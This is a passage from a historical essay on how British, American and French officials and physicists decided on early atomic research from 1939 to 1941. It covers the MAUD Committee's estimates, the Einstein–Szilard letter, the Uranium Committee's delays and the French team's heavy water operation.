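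The bomb report described a "double gun" in which conventional explosive would fire together two pieces of uranium-235, each too small to explode alone. A parachute would slow the bomb's fall so that the aircraft could get away. Later summaries differ on the numbers, partly because they confuse the critical mass with the mass of the bomb. *Turning the Corner*, for example, gives a critical mass of ten kilograms and a wait of about two years. The figures in the middle column below come from the MAUD Committee's general statement (1941).

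| | Estimate, July 1941 | Outcome by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 | About 64 kg of enriched uranium (Hiroshima) |
| Explosive effect | 1,800 tons of TNT | 12,500 tons or somewhat more (Hiroshima) |
| Weight | Gun of no more than 1 ton | Complete bomb of 4.4 tonnes |
| Output of plant | 1 kg a day, or three bombs a month | Enough uranium for one bomb |
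| Cost of plant | About £5 million ($20 million) | About $500 million for the American gaseous diffusion plant |
| Material for first bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 |

The committee's errors in mass and yield mattered little because its estimate of yield per kilogram was fairly close. The Hiroshima bomb contained nearly six times as much uranium as the committee had expected. The Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* puts the bomb's yield at 12,500 tons, seven times the committee's estimate. The committee expected about 160 tons of explosive effect from each kilogram, and the bomb produced about 195. This agreement was partly luck, since a bomb's efficiency depends heavily on how far it exceeds the critical mass. But an official who relied on the report would have had a fair idea of what a given quantity of uranium could do.

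The committee based its damage estimate on work by the physicist G. I. Taylor, which became an appendix to its report, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. Taylor calculated that the shock wave from a nuclear explosion would last longer than one from a chemical explosive, and so do more harm to buildings. To give officials a precedent, the committee also cited the ship carrying some 2,300 tons of explosives that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 and destroyed almost everything within three quarters of a mile.

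The committee made a much worse mistake about the cost. Its estimate of five million pounds was less than the price of a battleship. Ord puts gaseous diffusion at 27% of the Manhattan Project's budget, or about $500 million, which is 25 times the British figure. The comparison is inexact because the Americans built in a hurry and used a different design. But late in 1942, American planners estimated that a diffusion plant with the same output as the committee's, a kilogram a day, would cost $150 million.

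The barrier probably caused most of the trouble. The committee assumed it could use existing types of gauze and expected that finer gauze would make the plant smaller and cheaper. Nobody had run a barrier for long in uranium hexafluoride, and making one that survived the gas was among the hardest problems the American engineers faced. The committee admitted that bulk production of the gas still needed work "on a fairly large scale", and it wanted to test a 20-stage model before spending heavily. Its estimates were more accurate where its members had made measurements than where they were extrapolating from a laboratory to a factory.

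Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company, supplied the delivery date after consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers. It was about nineteen months too early. The first uranium bomb took 34 months from September 1942, when the American project was given priority and a general to lead it. The committee had allowed about 29 months, which was a respectable forecast for a project with American resources. The Americans also used three separation methods in sequence to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, two of which the committee had rejected. Under the committee's plan and budget, Britain would almost certainly have had no bomb by 1945.

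These two errors mattered because the government had asked whether a bomb would justify diverting effort during the war. If the committee had known that a bomb would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and arrive after Germany's surrender, it might well have answered no. But the committee also argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

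### From the report to Tube Alloys

Blackett was the committee's one clear dissenter. He thought the timetable unrealistic for Britain and wanted the project taken up with the Americans. His objection was to the engineering, so it did not conflict with James Chadwick's confidence in the physics. Chadwick told two American visitors that autumn that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if pure uranium-235 became available.

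The report's official route ran from the Ministry of Aircraft Production to the Scientific Advisory Committee of the War Cabinet, which Lord Hankey chaired, then to the Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and finally to Churchill. A shorter route ran through Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who had become Lord Cherwell that summer. He or a representative usually attended the technical committee.

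On 27 August 1941 Cherwell wrote to Churchill that the scientists on the project put the odds at ten to one on success within two years. He would not bet at anything like those odds himself, but he was clear that Britain had to go forward. It would be unforgivable, he wrote, to let the Germans develop the bomb first and defeat Britain or "reverse the verdict after they had been defeated".

In a minute to the Chiefs of Staff dated 30 August, Churchill wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but felt that "we must not stand in the path of improvement". He proposed to act as Cherwell suggested, with Sir John Anderson, the Lord President of the Council, as the responsible minister, and asked what the Chiefs thought. On 3 September they recommended immediate action with maximum priority.

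Hankey's panel was still hearing witnesses in September and reported near the end of the month. It supported the project, thought the two-year estimate too optimistic, and wanted the full-scale plant built in North America. By then its advice could affect how the project went ahead but could hardly stop it. Fakley writes that, after much unofficial lobbying, Churchill had made his decision before the official recommendations reached him.

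By November the project had an organisation, the Directorate of Tube Alloys, within the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. ICI released Wallace Akers to run it. Anderson supervised, advised by a council that included Hankey and Cherwell, and a technical committee brought together the scientists directing the work. Peierls, Simon and Halban all sat on this committee, a year and a half after the original committee had shut the refugees out. The choice of Akers was convenient but not entirely disinterested, since ICI had supplied the delivery date and the Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee* papers record that Halban had worked with the company on nuclear energy in 1941.

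Despite the words "maximum priority", Britain's 1941 decision did not commit it to building full-scale plants. Ministers faced that choice only in the summer of 1942, after preliminary experiments had shown how vast the plants would have to be. They chose to have them built in America because, according to HM Treasury's account, munitions production could not spare the resources and Britain lay within range of German bombers. In 1943 Britain spent about half a million pounds on the project, while the Americans already expected theirs to cost more than a billion dollars. British officials studied a wholly independent programme that year and concluded that it could not affect the war in Europe.

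### How far the estimate explains the decision

The order of events supports the view that governments were waiting for an estimate. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum offered only a critical mass and an assurance about the cost, but the low critical mass revived an inquiry that officials were close to dropping. Officials committed themselves about six weeks after they received a plan with a price, an output and a date. The British case suggests that a government can fund research on an estimate of critical mass, but wants a costed plan for a plant before it commits itself.

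Fear of Germany explains the timing less well, because it was constant. It prompted the warning about Congo ore in April 1939, which led to almost nothing. The Churchill Archive attributes the end of Churchill's doubts to Cherwell's warning about the Germans. That may be right, but Churchill did not mention Germany in his minute to the Chiefs. When he published the minute in 1945, he recalled thinking of the effect of ordinary high explosive, which Britain had recently experienced. Fear probably made officials more willing to accept an uncertain estimate. It also kept the factories out of Britain.

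The people who made the estimate were also unusually well placed to do so. Chadwick, Simon and Peierls were judging their own experiments and calculations, so they did not need an official to understand an outsider's paper. Churchill had been reading and writing about nuclear energy under Lindemann's guidance since the 1920s. The International Churchill Society (2022) quotes a 1931 article in which he wrote of this energy that "what is lacking is the match to set the bonfire alight". But Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, finds that Churchill had only a dim idea of the weapon's revolutionary potential even later in the war. In August 1941 he seems to have relied more on his trust in Cherwell than on his own judgement of the physics.

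Cherwell's access probably did not change the outcome. Hankey's panel reached the same conclusion through ordinary channels about four weeks later, although its members may have known by then what the prime minister wanted. Without Cherwell, Britain would probably still have set up something like Tube Alloys before the end of 1941.

Very few people had to agree to the decision to build. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, no British Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions until Clement Attlee became prime minister in 1945. Hymans describes Churchill repeatedly refusing to let Anderson fully brief the Cabinet, the service ministers or even the Chiefs of Staff. "What can they do about it?" Churchill wrote on one such request in March 1944. This made the 1941 decision quick because ministers with competing claims on steel, power and skilled labour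 had no chance to object. It also meant that few people outside the project could question whether a plant with 70,000 square metres of untested barrier would cost less than a battleship.

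## The American Uranium Committee and the charge of official delay

The United States had a government committee on uranium in October 1939, nearly six months before Britain, but did not commit itself to building a bomb any sooner. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, blamed the officials. In his view, he and his friends had warned them clearly, and they had responded with polite interest, small sums of money and long silences. The best-known complaint against Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, is that he kept the British report of 1941 to himself, but Szilard's grievances go back to 1939.

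Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1934 he took out a British patent on the idea and asked for it to stay secret, though nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Szilard had no job in 1939, and officials who heard from him could not easily tell whether his ideas were sound.

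### Secrecy and the Navy

Late in January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility that fission releases neutrons. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and put the chance at about ten per cent. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, dictated some twenty years later, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. By his account, Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

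Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March saw the neutrons with his colleague Walter Zinn. Fermi's group soon saw them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor, John Tate, not to print them yet. Weart reconstructs the plan behind this request in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would hold them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed for Britain, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work.

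Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. It had already published its own discovery of the neutrons, because Szilard had written in February only that a cable might follow, and none had come. Fermi had also written to Paris two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. The French doubted that everyone would obey a pact proposed, as far as they could see, by two refugees, and they needed publications to raise money for a reactor. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided to publish as well. He had heard that physicists in Illinois already knew the results, but only one man there did, and Szilard had told him in confidence.

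The physicists approached the Navy during this argument. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, thought the matter too serious for physicists to handle alone, so Pegram telephoned the Navy Department and Fermi went to Washington. Fermi, who thought a bomb unlikely, gave the officers a cautious account. Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser who attended, afterwards rang a physicist he knew to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. The only result was a $1,500 contribution from the Navy. When Szilard asked Gunn for money in July, Gunn replied that the Navy could hardly support such research but would like to hear of any results. The Army also turned Szilard down, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy page.

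It is hard to call this a clear warning, because the Navy first heard from a Nobel laureate who was not alarmed, and the man it heard from next was alarmed but held no post.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Early in July Szilard calculated that uranium in graphite had a much better chance of sustaining a chain reaction than uranium in water, which he and Fermi had just tried. Fermi had left for the summer. Pegram agreed that the matter looked urgent but thought nobody could do anything useful until the autumn. Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians.

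Szilard and Wigner found Einstein at a cabin on Long Island. He had not heard of the chain reaction, but he understood its significance at once and was willing to write to a Belgian minister. Wigner wanted to give the State Department two weeks to object. Szilard then asked a refugee economist for advice, which led him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for the New Deal. Sachs advised him to bypass government departments and offered to deliver a letter to President Roosevelt personally. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because neither he nor Einstein knew how long a letter the president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

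In a letter reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future. He called bombs "conceivable - though much less certain". A bomb carried by boat might destroy a port and some of the land around it, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

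Einstein wrote at least as firmly about uranium supply. American ore was poor, Canada and the former Czechoslovakia had some good ore, and the Congo was the most important source. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. He thought this might be because the son of a senior German foreign ministry official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating the American experiments.

Einstein's requests were modest and did not include a weapons programme. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone the president trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep departments informed, attend to the ore supply and raise money from private donors.

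Szilard enclosed a memorandum, *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939), that was more precise about the bomb. He explained that all the work so far concerned slowed neutrons, and that it was "an open question" whether fast ones could sustain a chain reaction. If they could, he wrote, very dangerous bombs would be easy to make. He added that physicists had already devised experiments to settle the question and that only organisation was missing.

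Ten weeks passed between the date on the letter and Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt did not have the letter during that time, although OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* states that he took over two months to see Sachs after receiving it. Szilard gave the letter to Sachs in mid-August, and Sachs insisted on presenting it in person because he believed public figures saw too much print to absorb any more. Germany then invaded Poland, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Sachs could not get an appointment in August or September. Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, a third Hungarian physicist, were preparing to look for another messenger when Sachs got his appointment. Sachs may have been right, since a posted letter might have got lost in a department, but the project's supporters had themselves chosen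 to have it delivered in person.

Roosevelt acted quickly once he heard the case, and the new committee met ten days after Sachs's first visit. According to OSTI, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funds on the first day, but Sachs won him over at breakfast on the second. In the museum's shorter account, Roosevelt remarks that Sachs wants to see that the Nazis "don't blow us up" and tells his aide that this requires action.

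### Six thousand dollars

The Advisory Committee on Uranium consisted of Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, Colonel Keith Adamson of Army Ordnance and Commander Gilbert Hoover of the Navy. Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended the first meeting on 21 October as guests, along with one government physicist and one from the Carnegie Institution.

Szilard and his friends had intended to ask only for official approval, which they could then show to private foundations. Money came up by accident when Teller passed on a colleague's view that nobody could usefully spend more than $15,000 on the research, and Adamson asked how much they wanted. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson replied at length that a new weapon takes two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars. Wigner said that in that case perhaps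 someone could cut the Army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the money. This is Szilard's account, which he may have embellished over two decades, but the $6,000 is in the official record.

They wanted the graphite to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. If the figure was low, a reactor of graphite and natural uranium should work.

The committee's report to Roosevelt, dated 1 November, proposed more than the committee's budget could cover. Smyth records eight recommendations, including buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. At the price Szilard had quoted to Briggs, the oxide alone would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars. *Early Government Support* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the members as also telling Roosevelt that if the reaction proved explosive, it could produce bombs with a destructiveness "vastly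 greater than anything now known". Roosevelt read the report and had it kept on file.

Szilard and his friends then heard nothing for months. Briggs did not report the transfer of the $6,000 until 20 February 1940. Fermi had no graphite and worked on cosmic rays. Szilard later called it "an incredible fact" that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States was running an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

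Szilard broke the silence with an implied threat to publish. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a chain-reacting system from graphite and uranium. Einstein then wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear in print unless someone held it up, and that the German government had taken over a second Berlin institute for uranium work. Sachs informed Roosevelt, who asked for another meeting. Briggs at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi for secrecy, which angered Sachs, but both men attended in late April. The committee made no definite recommendation, preferring to wait for Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbed neutrons, which was by then under way. By mid-May Fermi had found that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had believed.

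On 15 June an advisory group that included Fermi, Szilard and Wigner recommended spending about $40,000 on further measurements and $100,000 on materials for an experiment a fifth to a quarter of the size needed for a chain reaction. Briggs told the group, apparently at this meeting, that it would dissolve at the end of the day. By Szilard's account, Briggs feared that Congress would investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and failed, and that it would then be awkward if some of the advisers were not "citizens of long standing". Wigner wrote Briggs a very polite letter offering to help with any defence work except uranium.

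That month Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), led by Vannevar Bush, and placed the Uranium Committee under it. The two officers left, Briggs stayed as chairman, and six scientists joined him, including Pegram, Gunn, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicists Merle Tuve and Gregory Breit. According to the museum, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership. But Breit was born in the Russian Empire, so the actual rule was probably closer to the one Szilard remembered. Breit often consulted Wigner and Teller with Briggs's permission, which softened the exclusion a little.

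The first NDRC contract gave Columbia $40,000 for a year from 1 November 1940. Before that, the project had spent only about $3,200 of its government money on graphite and cadmium. The contract also gave Szilard a salary of $4,000 a year.

| What the physicists asked for | When | What they got | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy money for faster experiments | July 1939 | Nothing | |
| A link to the White House | 15 August 1939, through Sachs | Committee meeting, 21 October 1939 | 67 days, 57 of them before Sachs saw Roosevelt |
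| $6,000, mainly for graphite | 21 October 1939 | Transfer reported 20 February 1940 | 122 days |
| $140,000 for measurements and a partial reactor | 15 June 1940 | $40,000 from 1 November 1940 | 139 days |

Lack of money is only part of the explanation. Over the winter and spring of 1940–41 the NDRC added contracts at about a dozen other institutions, and by November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000. Britain had spent about as much on all its laboratory contracts as the NDRC spent on its first contract with Columbia, and had obtained a design for a bomb and a plan for a factory. Britain had asked its physicists about a bomb, whereas the Americans spent most of 1940 investigating whether a reactor would work.

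### From a private pact to a censorship committee

Szilard revived his secrecy campaign in the spring of 1940. When he suggested withholding the new measurement of carbon's neutron absorption, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram now sided with Szilard, and the figure was not published. Withholding it may have been the campaign's most valuable result. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons for a reactor, and the German project turned to scarce heavy water. Bothe might have caught his error if Fermi's figure had been published.

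In April 1940 Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. Editors who had doubts about a paper on fission sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a subcommittee that included Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner, and then told the editors whether to print it. The arrangement was voluntary, and by Smyth's account physicists cooperated fully. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted a paper on plutonium in January 1941, but the *Physical Review* printed it only after the war. According to APS News (2024), Tate listed it among 18 nuclear papers and letters when he asked the president of the American Physical Society whether to publish them.

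Wellerstein sees the later secrecy of the American bomb project as growing out of these steps, with individuals first censoring themselves before the journals, then civilian officials, and finally the Army took over. He considers this Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the letter. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of a 2015 study by Grace for an AI risk research institute, concludes that the secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, though other causes had already put it far behind.

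Secrecy also hindered the American effort. Weart lists three crucial findings from the spring of 1940 that nobody published. Fermi's group found that carbon would work as a moderator, Louis Turner at Princeton realised that a reactor would make plutonium, and Frisch and Peierls in Birmingham calculated that a bomb would need only a feasible amount of uranium-235. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of Turner's idea, and Szilard learned of it because Turner wrote to him. Briggs could not have found the British calculation in the published literature, and he had no one working on a calculation of his own.

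### The case for the officials

Until the summer of 1941 nobody had given the committee a workable proposal for a bomb. Einstein had described a bomb that might have to be carried by ship. The museum cites an early estimate by Teller that a critical mass could require as much as 30 tons of uranium. The evidence was thin even for a reactor. In June 1939 Szilard and Fermi believed that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. An official who committed large sums that month would have been funding a mistaken design.

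Szilard himself gave Briggs good reasons to go slowly. Five days after the first meeting, he sent Briggs a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939). He wrote that nobody could forecast whether a large experiment would succeed, and advised against spending money on one until Fermi had measured carbon's absorption of neutrons. He also wrote that buying ore "can hardly be recommended at the present time" if the government had to pay for it. This advice is much more cautious than his recollections suggest, and Briggs largely followed it.

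The country was also at peace until December 1941, and many Americans wanted it to stay out of the war. The committee had no appropriation and depended on Army and Navy funds. Private industry was no more willing to take risks. In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend or give him about $2,000 worth of graphite. An executive replied that he was a gambling man himself but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company later offered only to sell it. Adamson agreed to pay for the graphite despite his doubts about new weapons.

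Physicists were also scarce, and radar work was a better use of most of them because it was likely to produce results in the present war. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the need for physicists in radar does not excuse the delays of 1939, before the NDRC existed. It also does not apply well to Szilard, who had no position, or to Fermi, who was studying cosmic rays while he waited.

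Wellerstein defends the committee more broadly, arguing that its task was to pay for experiments that would show whether reactors or bombs were feasible in the current war. Nobody had asked it to build anything, so it could hardly be blamed for not building sooner. He also thinks that a similar body would have appeared by 1940 without the letter, perhaps within the Navy or under Bush. If so, Szilard overestimated both what he had achieved in October 1939 and how much the officials then wasted.

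### Errors and gaps in knowledge

Some of the decisions that look worst in hindsight were reasonable. The committee was right to wait for the carbon figure before paying for a large experiment, since every physicist involved agreed that the next step depended on it. The decision not to pursue Congo ore in the autumn of 1939 was also defensible, given Szilard's own advice. That position became harder to defend after Germany invaded Belgium in May 1940, and Sachs and Briggs took up the question of supply within weeks. The uncertainty about the critical mass of uranium-235 was also real.

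The four-month delay in handing over $6,000 was an error of judgement. The committee had accepted that one cheap measurement would settle what to do next, yet it let the measurement wait. It could have recognised this mistake without knowing any more physics. Fermi did not press for the money, which makes the delay easier to understand, but the chairman had told the President that a "thorough investigation" was worth supporting and could have pressed for the money himself.

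Dissolving the advisory group was also a poor decision. Fermi and Szilard had produced most of the figures the committee relied on, and Briggs had no reason to doubt their judgement. He was right to see Congress as a political risk, but he could have dealt with it by keeping them as advisers to a board of American citizens, roughly as Breit later did when he consulted Wigner and Teller. The pause that followed was somewhat shorter than the six months Szilard remembered, and the creation of the NDRC probably caused part of it.

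The committee's most serious mistake was to neglect the fast-neutron question. Szilard had written in his August 1939 memorandum, which went to Roosevelt with Einstein's letter, that a bomb depended on this question and that experiments to settle it were ready. By April 1940 the committee knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which made the pure isotope the obvious subject to investigate, but it never assigned anyone to calculate how much a bomb would need. The refugees share the blame, since Szilard's October memorandum dealt with graphite, oxide and ore, and the group that met in June 1940 asked for money only for a reactor.

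But a prompt answer might not have helped. The available published measurement was by Tuve, who joined the committee that summer, and it would have made a uranium-235 bomb look impossible. The committee would then have had to decide whether to trust that figure or fund a better measurement.

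## France, and the view that access to leaders decided the pace

Another explanation of why some governments moved faster than others is that the physics was much the same everywhere, so the pace depended on whether a physicist could reach someone with power and be believed. Szilard needed an economist to carry Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, and it took ten weeks to reach him. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie could simply ask to see the armaments minister.

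France is the best case for this view. Joliot-Curie had shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in chemistry with his wife Irène, who served briefly as a junior minister for research in the left-wing government of 1936. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview*, Weart says that French scientists and the politicians of that government had gone to school together. The scientists were also used to asking ministers and industrialists for money, so Joliot-Curie already knew how to get what a laboratory needed from the state when war came.

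### Counting the neutrons

Early in 1939 Joliot-Curie formed a team with Hans Halban, an Austrian physicist who specialised in neutrons, and Lew Kowarski, a Russian-born engineer who had worked part-time as Joliot-Curie's secretary. On 19 February the team began two experiments to find out whether fission releases neutrons. Delime (2022), in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, reconstructs their work from archives and interviews.

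Halban's team placed a neutron source at the centre of a tank of water in which they had dissolved a uranium salt. They measured how many neutrons reached each distance with strips of metal that become radioactive when neutrons strike them, then repeated the measurement with a salt that contained no uranium. Far from the source, the number of neutrons fell more slowly with distance in the uranium solution, so fission had to be adding neutrons.

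Kowarski's experiment tested the energy of the neutrons from fission. The neutrons from his source were too slow to turn sulphur into radioactive phosphorus, but those from fission might be fast enough. He surrounded the source with uranium, put both in a solution containing sulphur, and found radioactive phosphorus.

Kowarski took their paper to the airport on 8 March, and *Nature* printed it on 18 March. A second paper, published on 22 April, reported 3.5 ± 0.7 neutrons per fission. The modern value for slow neutrons in uranium-235 is about 2.4, but either number is high enough to make a chain reaction plausible.

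These papers also helped physicists in other countries get officials to listen. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second paper appeared. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) notes that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt credits Joliot-Curie's work first, then that of Fermi and Szilard.

### Patents and a mining company

Joliot-Curie at first opposed taking out patents. He was a socialist, and the Curies had always left practical applications to others. Francis Perrin, who had joined the team as its theorist, persuaded him that foreign companies might otherwise patent the ideas and block further research. Halban also favoured patents, partly because he hoped to make money from them. The four men gave their rights to the state research fund and arranged for at least half of any income to go to research.

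The French team filed three patents at the start of May 1939. La Radioactivité's *A nuclear phenomenon that escaped the hands of physicists* translates the titles as a device for energy production, a method for stabilising it, and a "method for perfecting explosive charges". The third set out the principle of an atomic bomb, ten months before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. But the only critical mass the team had calculated was Perrin's 40 tonnes of natural uranium oxide, which did not show how large a bomb would need to be.

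On 4 May Joliot-Curie wrote to the Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo. The company already had ties to the Curies. It extracted radium by methods that came from their research and sold it to their institute at a favourable price. Joliot-Curie met the company's president in Brussels on 8 May, and five days later a company director came to Paris and initialled a draft agreement. The company would supply five tonnes of uranium oxide for a trial and fifty more if the trial succeeded. In return it would take 20% of the profits in France, 80% in Belgium and half everywhere else.

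Nobody signed the final version. The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt later suspected that the company had stalled because British scientists had told it that same month how important uranium might be. The first five tonnes still arrived in June, and the total eventually reached eight. The British government had bought none that spring. No French minister was involved in the delivery, so Joliot-Curie benefited here from access to a company.

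### Why the team needed heavy water

During the summer the team packed wet uranium oxide into copper spheres of increasing size and counted neutrons again. They were trying to find out how many neutrons each generation of fissions passes on to the next. If that ratio, $k$, is below one, the chain dies out. Kowarski gives an example with a ratio of 0.8 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*. A hundred neutrons produce eighty, which produce sixty-four, then about fifty-one, and so on. The number of neutrons that result from each original one, counting the original, is

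$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

which comes to five when $k$ is 0.8. As $k$ approaches one, the sum grows without limit. An experiment far too small to run by itself can therefore still show how close a mixture is to a self-sustaining reaction.

The French mixture was far from sustaining a chain reaction. In October Kowarski predicted the result for a sphere 90 centimetres across, and the measurement matched, but $k$ was well below one. The team concluded that a uniform mixture of natural uranium and ordinary hydrogen would almost certainly never work. The possible remedies were to enrich the uranium in uranium-235, separate the uranium and the moderator into lumps, or replace the ordinary water with heavy water. The team left these conclusions with the Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope on 30 October.

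Deuterium, the heavier hydrogen in heavy water, absorbs neutrons several hundred times less readily than ordinary hydrogen. Halban had noticed the low absorption in 1937, while working with Otto Frisch in Copenhagen.

The alternative was graphite. At the end of December Halban fetched ten tonnes of it from Grenoble and found that carbon's cross-section for absorbing neutrons was at most 0.006 barns, little more than half the earlier estimate. That was encouraging, but industrial graphite contained too many impurities for him to be sure of the true value. Kowarski argued that heavy water was the only practical choice, and the others agreed.

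### The minister

The graphite had come through Raoul Dautry, an engineer and railway administrator who became armaments minister when the war began. Joliot-Curie went to see him that autumn. Dautry did not believe aircraft would play much part in the war, but he had read about nuclear energy in a popular science magazine and thought it important. According to Delime, he promised Joliot-Curie unlimited help.

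The funding was still modest. In February 1940 Dautry approved 500,000 francs to expand the laboratory. This was twice its annual budget but only about $11,000 at the official exchange rate, about $5,000 more than the Uranium Committee's $6,000. Dautry helped more by obtaining things that were hard to buy in wartime.

The minister was less help with staffing. Perrin wanted an active part in the war and joined an anti-aircraft unit near Paris. The army or other laboratories took most of the technicians, so Halban and Kowarski had to make most of the tedious measurements themselves, with no theorist to help them. Joliot-Curie spent the last three months of 1939 mainly on obtaining supplies. At the end of April 1940 he was still complaining to a colleague that France had no central body to coordinate its defence research, a lack that one sympathetic minister could not make up for.

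### The heavy water operation

The Norwegian firm Norsk Hydro was the only company in the world that made heavy water in quantity. At Rjukan, it used hydroelectric power to split water and get hydrogen for fertiliser. Electricity releases ordinary hydrogen more readily than deuterium, so the remaining water gradually becomes richer in deuterium. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, calculates that even one litre of water enriched to 10% requires 2,700 litres of natural water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity. This would be extremely expensive for anyone who did not already want the hydrogen. Norsk Hydro had sold nearly pure heavy water since 1935 for about 50 cents a gram, a tenth of the American price.

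Norsk Hydro's largest shareholder was a French bank, the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas. The German chemical company IG Farben also held shares, and in January 1940 it tried to place a large order. Norsk Hydro delayed its answer and refused early in February. Norsk Hydro also warned the French government that German firms were trying to buy its whole supply, according to the historian Rebecca Erbelding in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*.

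On 13 February Joliot-Curie gave Dautry a five-page report in which Kowarski estimated the Norwegian stock of heavy water at 200 litres and asked for all of it. A week later Dautry brought Joliot-Curie together with Jacques Allier, a lieutenant in military intelligence who had worked for the French bank and knew Norsk Hydro well. Allier agreed to go to Norway in secret and obtain the heavy water, or to sabotage it if he could not.

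Dautry worried about Halban and Kowarski, who had become French citizens only the previous year, and at first wanted them off the project. Joliot-Curie vouched for them and said that he could not replace them. They compromised by sending both men on compulsory holidays, Kowarski to an island off Brittany and Halban to one in the Mediterranean. Nobody had told the local commander on Halban's island about the arrangement, and when he heard Halban's German accent he put a policeman outside his door. Four months later Briggs had a similar worry about foreign-born advisers and dissolved his advisory group. The French team survived because Dautry trusted Joliot-Curie, who was willing to vouch for the other two.

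Allier left Paris on 28 February. In Oslo he told Axel Aubert, Norsk Hydro's director, what the heavy water was for. Aubert handed over the entire stock and promised France all future production, more than a tonne a year, with no payment until the war ended. Aubert said that he himself would be shot for this if France lost.

The stock came to about 185 kilograms, or a little over 165 litres. At the 1935 price it would have cost more than $90,000. Allier had a workman weld 26 aluminium cans to hold it, and on the night of 9 March his team drove them some 200 kilometres over icy mountain roads to Oslo.

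French counter-intelligence had warned Allier that German agents were watching him, so he openly booked seats on a flight to Amsterdam, then boarded a plane to Scotland at the last moment. German fighters forced the Amsterdam flight to land at Hamburg, where the Germans searched it and found nothing. Waltham writes that Allier flew out with all 26 cans. Delime, whose account is more detailed, writes that he took thirteen and his colleagues followed with the rest the next day. Both agree that every can reached Scotland. The whole stock was in Paris by 16 March, 25 days after Dautry's meeting with Allier and Joliot-Curie. Germany invaded Norway on 9 April.

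### The removal to Britain

The team had the heavy water for only two months before the German army broke through in northern France. On 16 May Halban took the cans to Clermont-Ferrand, in the centre of the country, where he hoped to set up a new laboratory. The cans were kept in a prison at Riom for part of the next month. Kowarski followed on 6 June with a convoy of army lorries carrying the uranium oxide, some graphite and the instruments.

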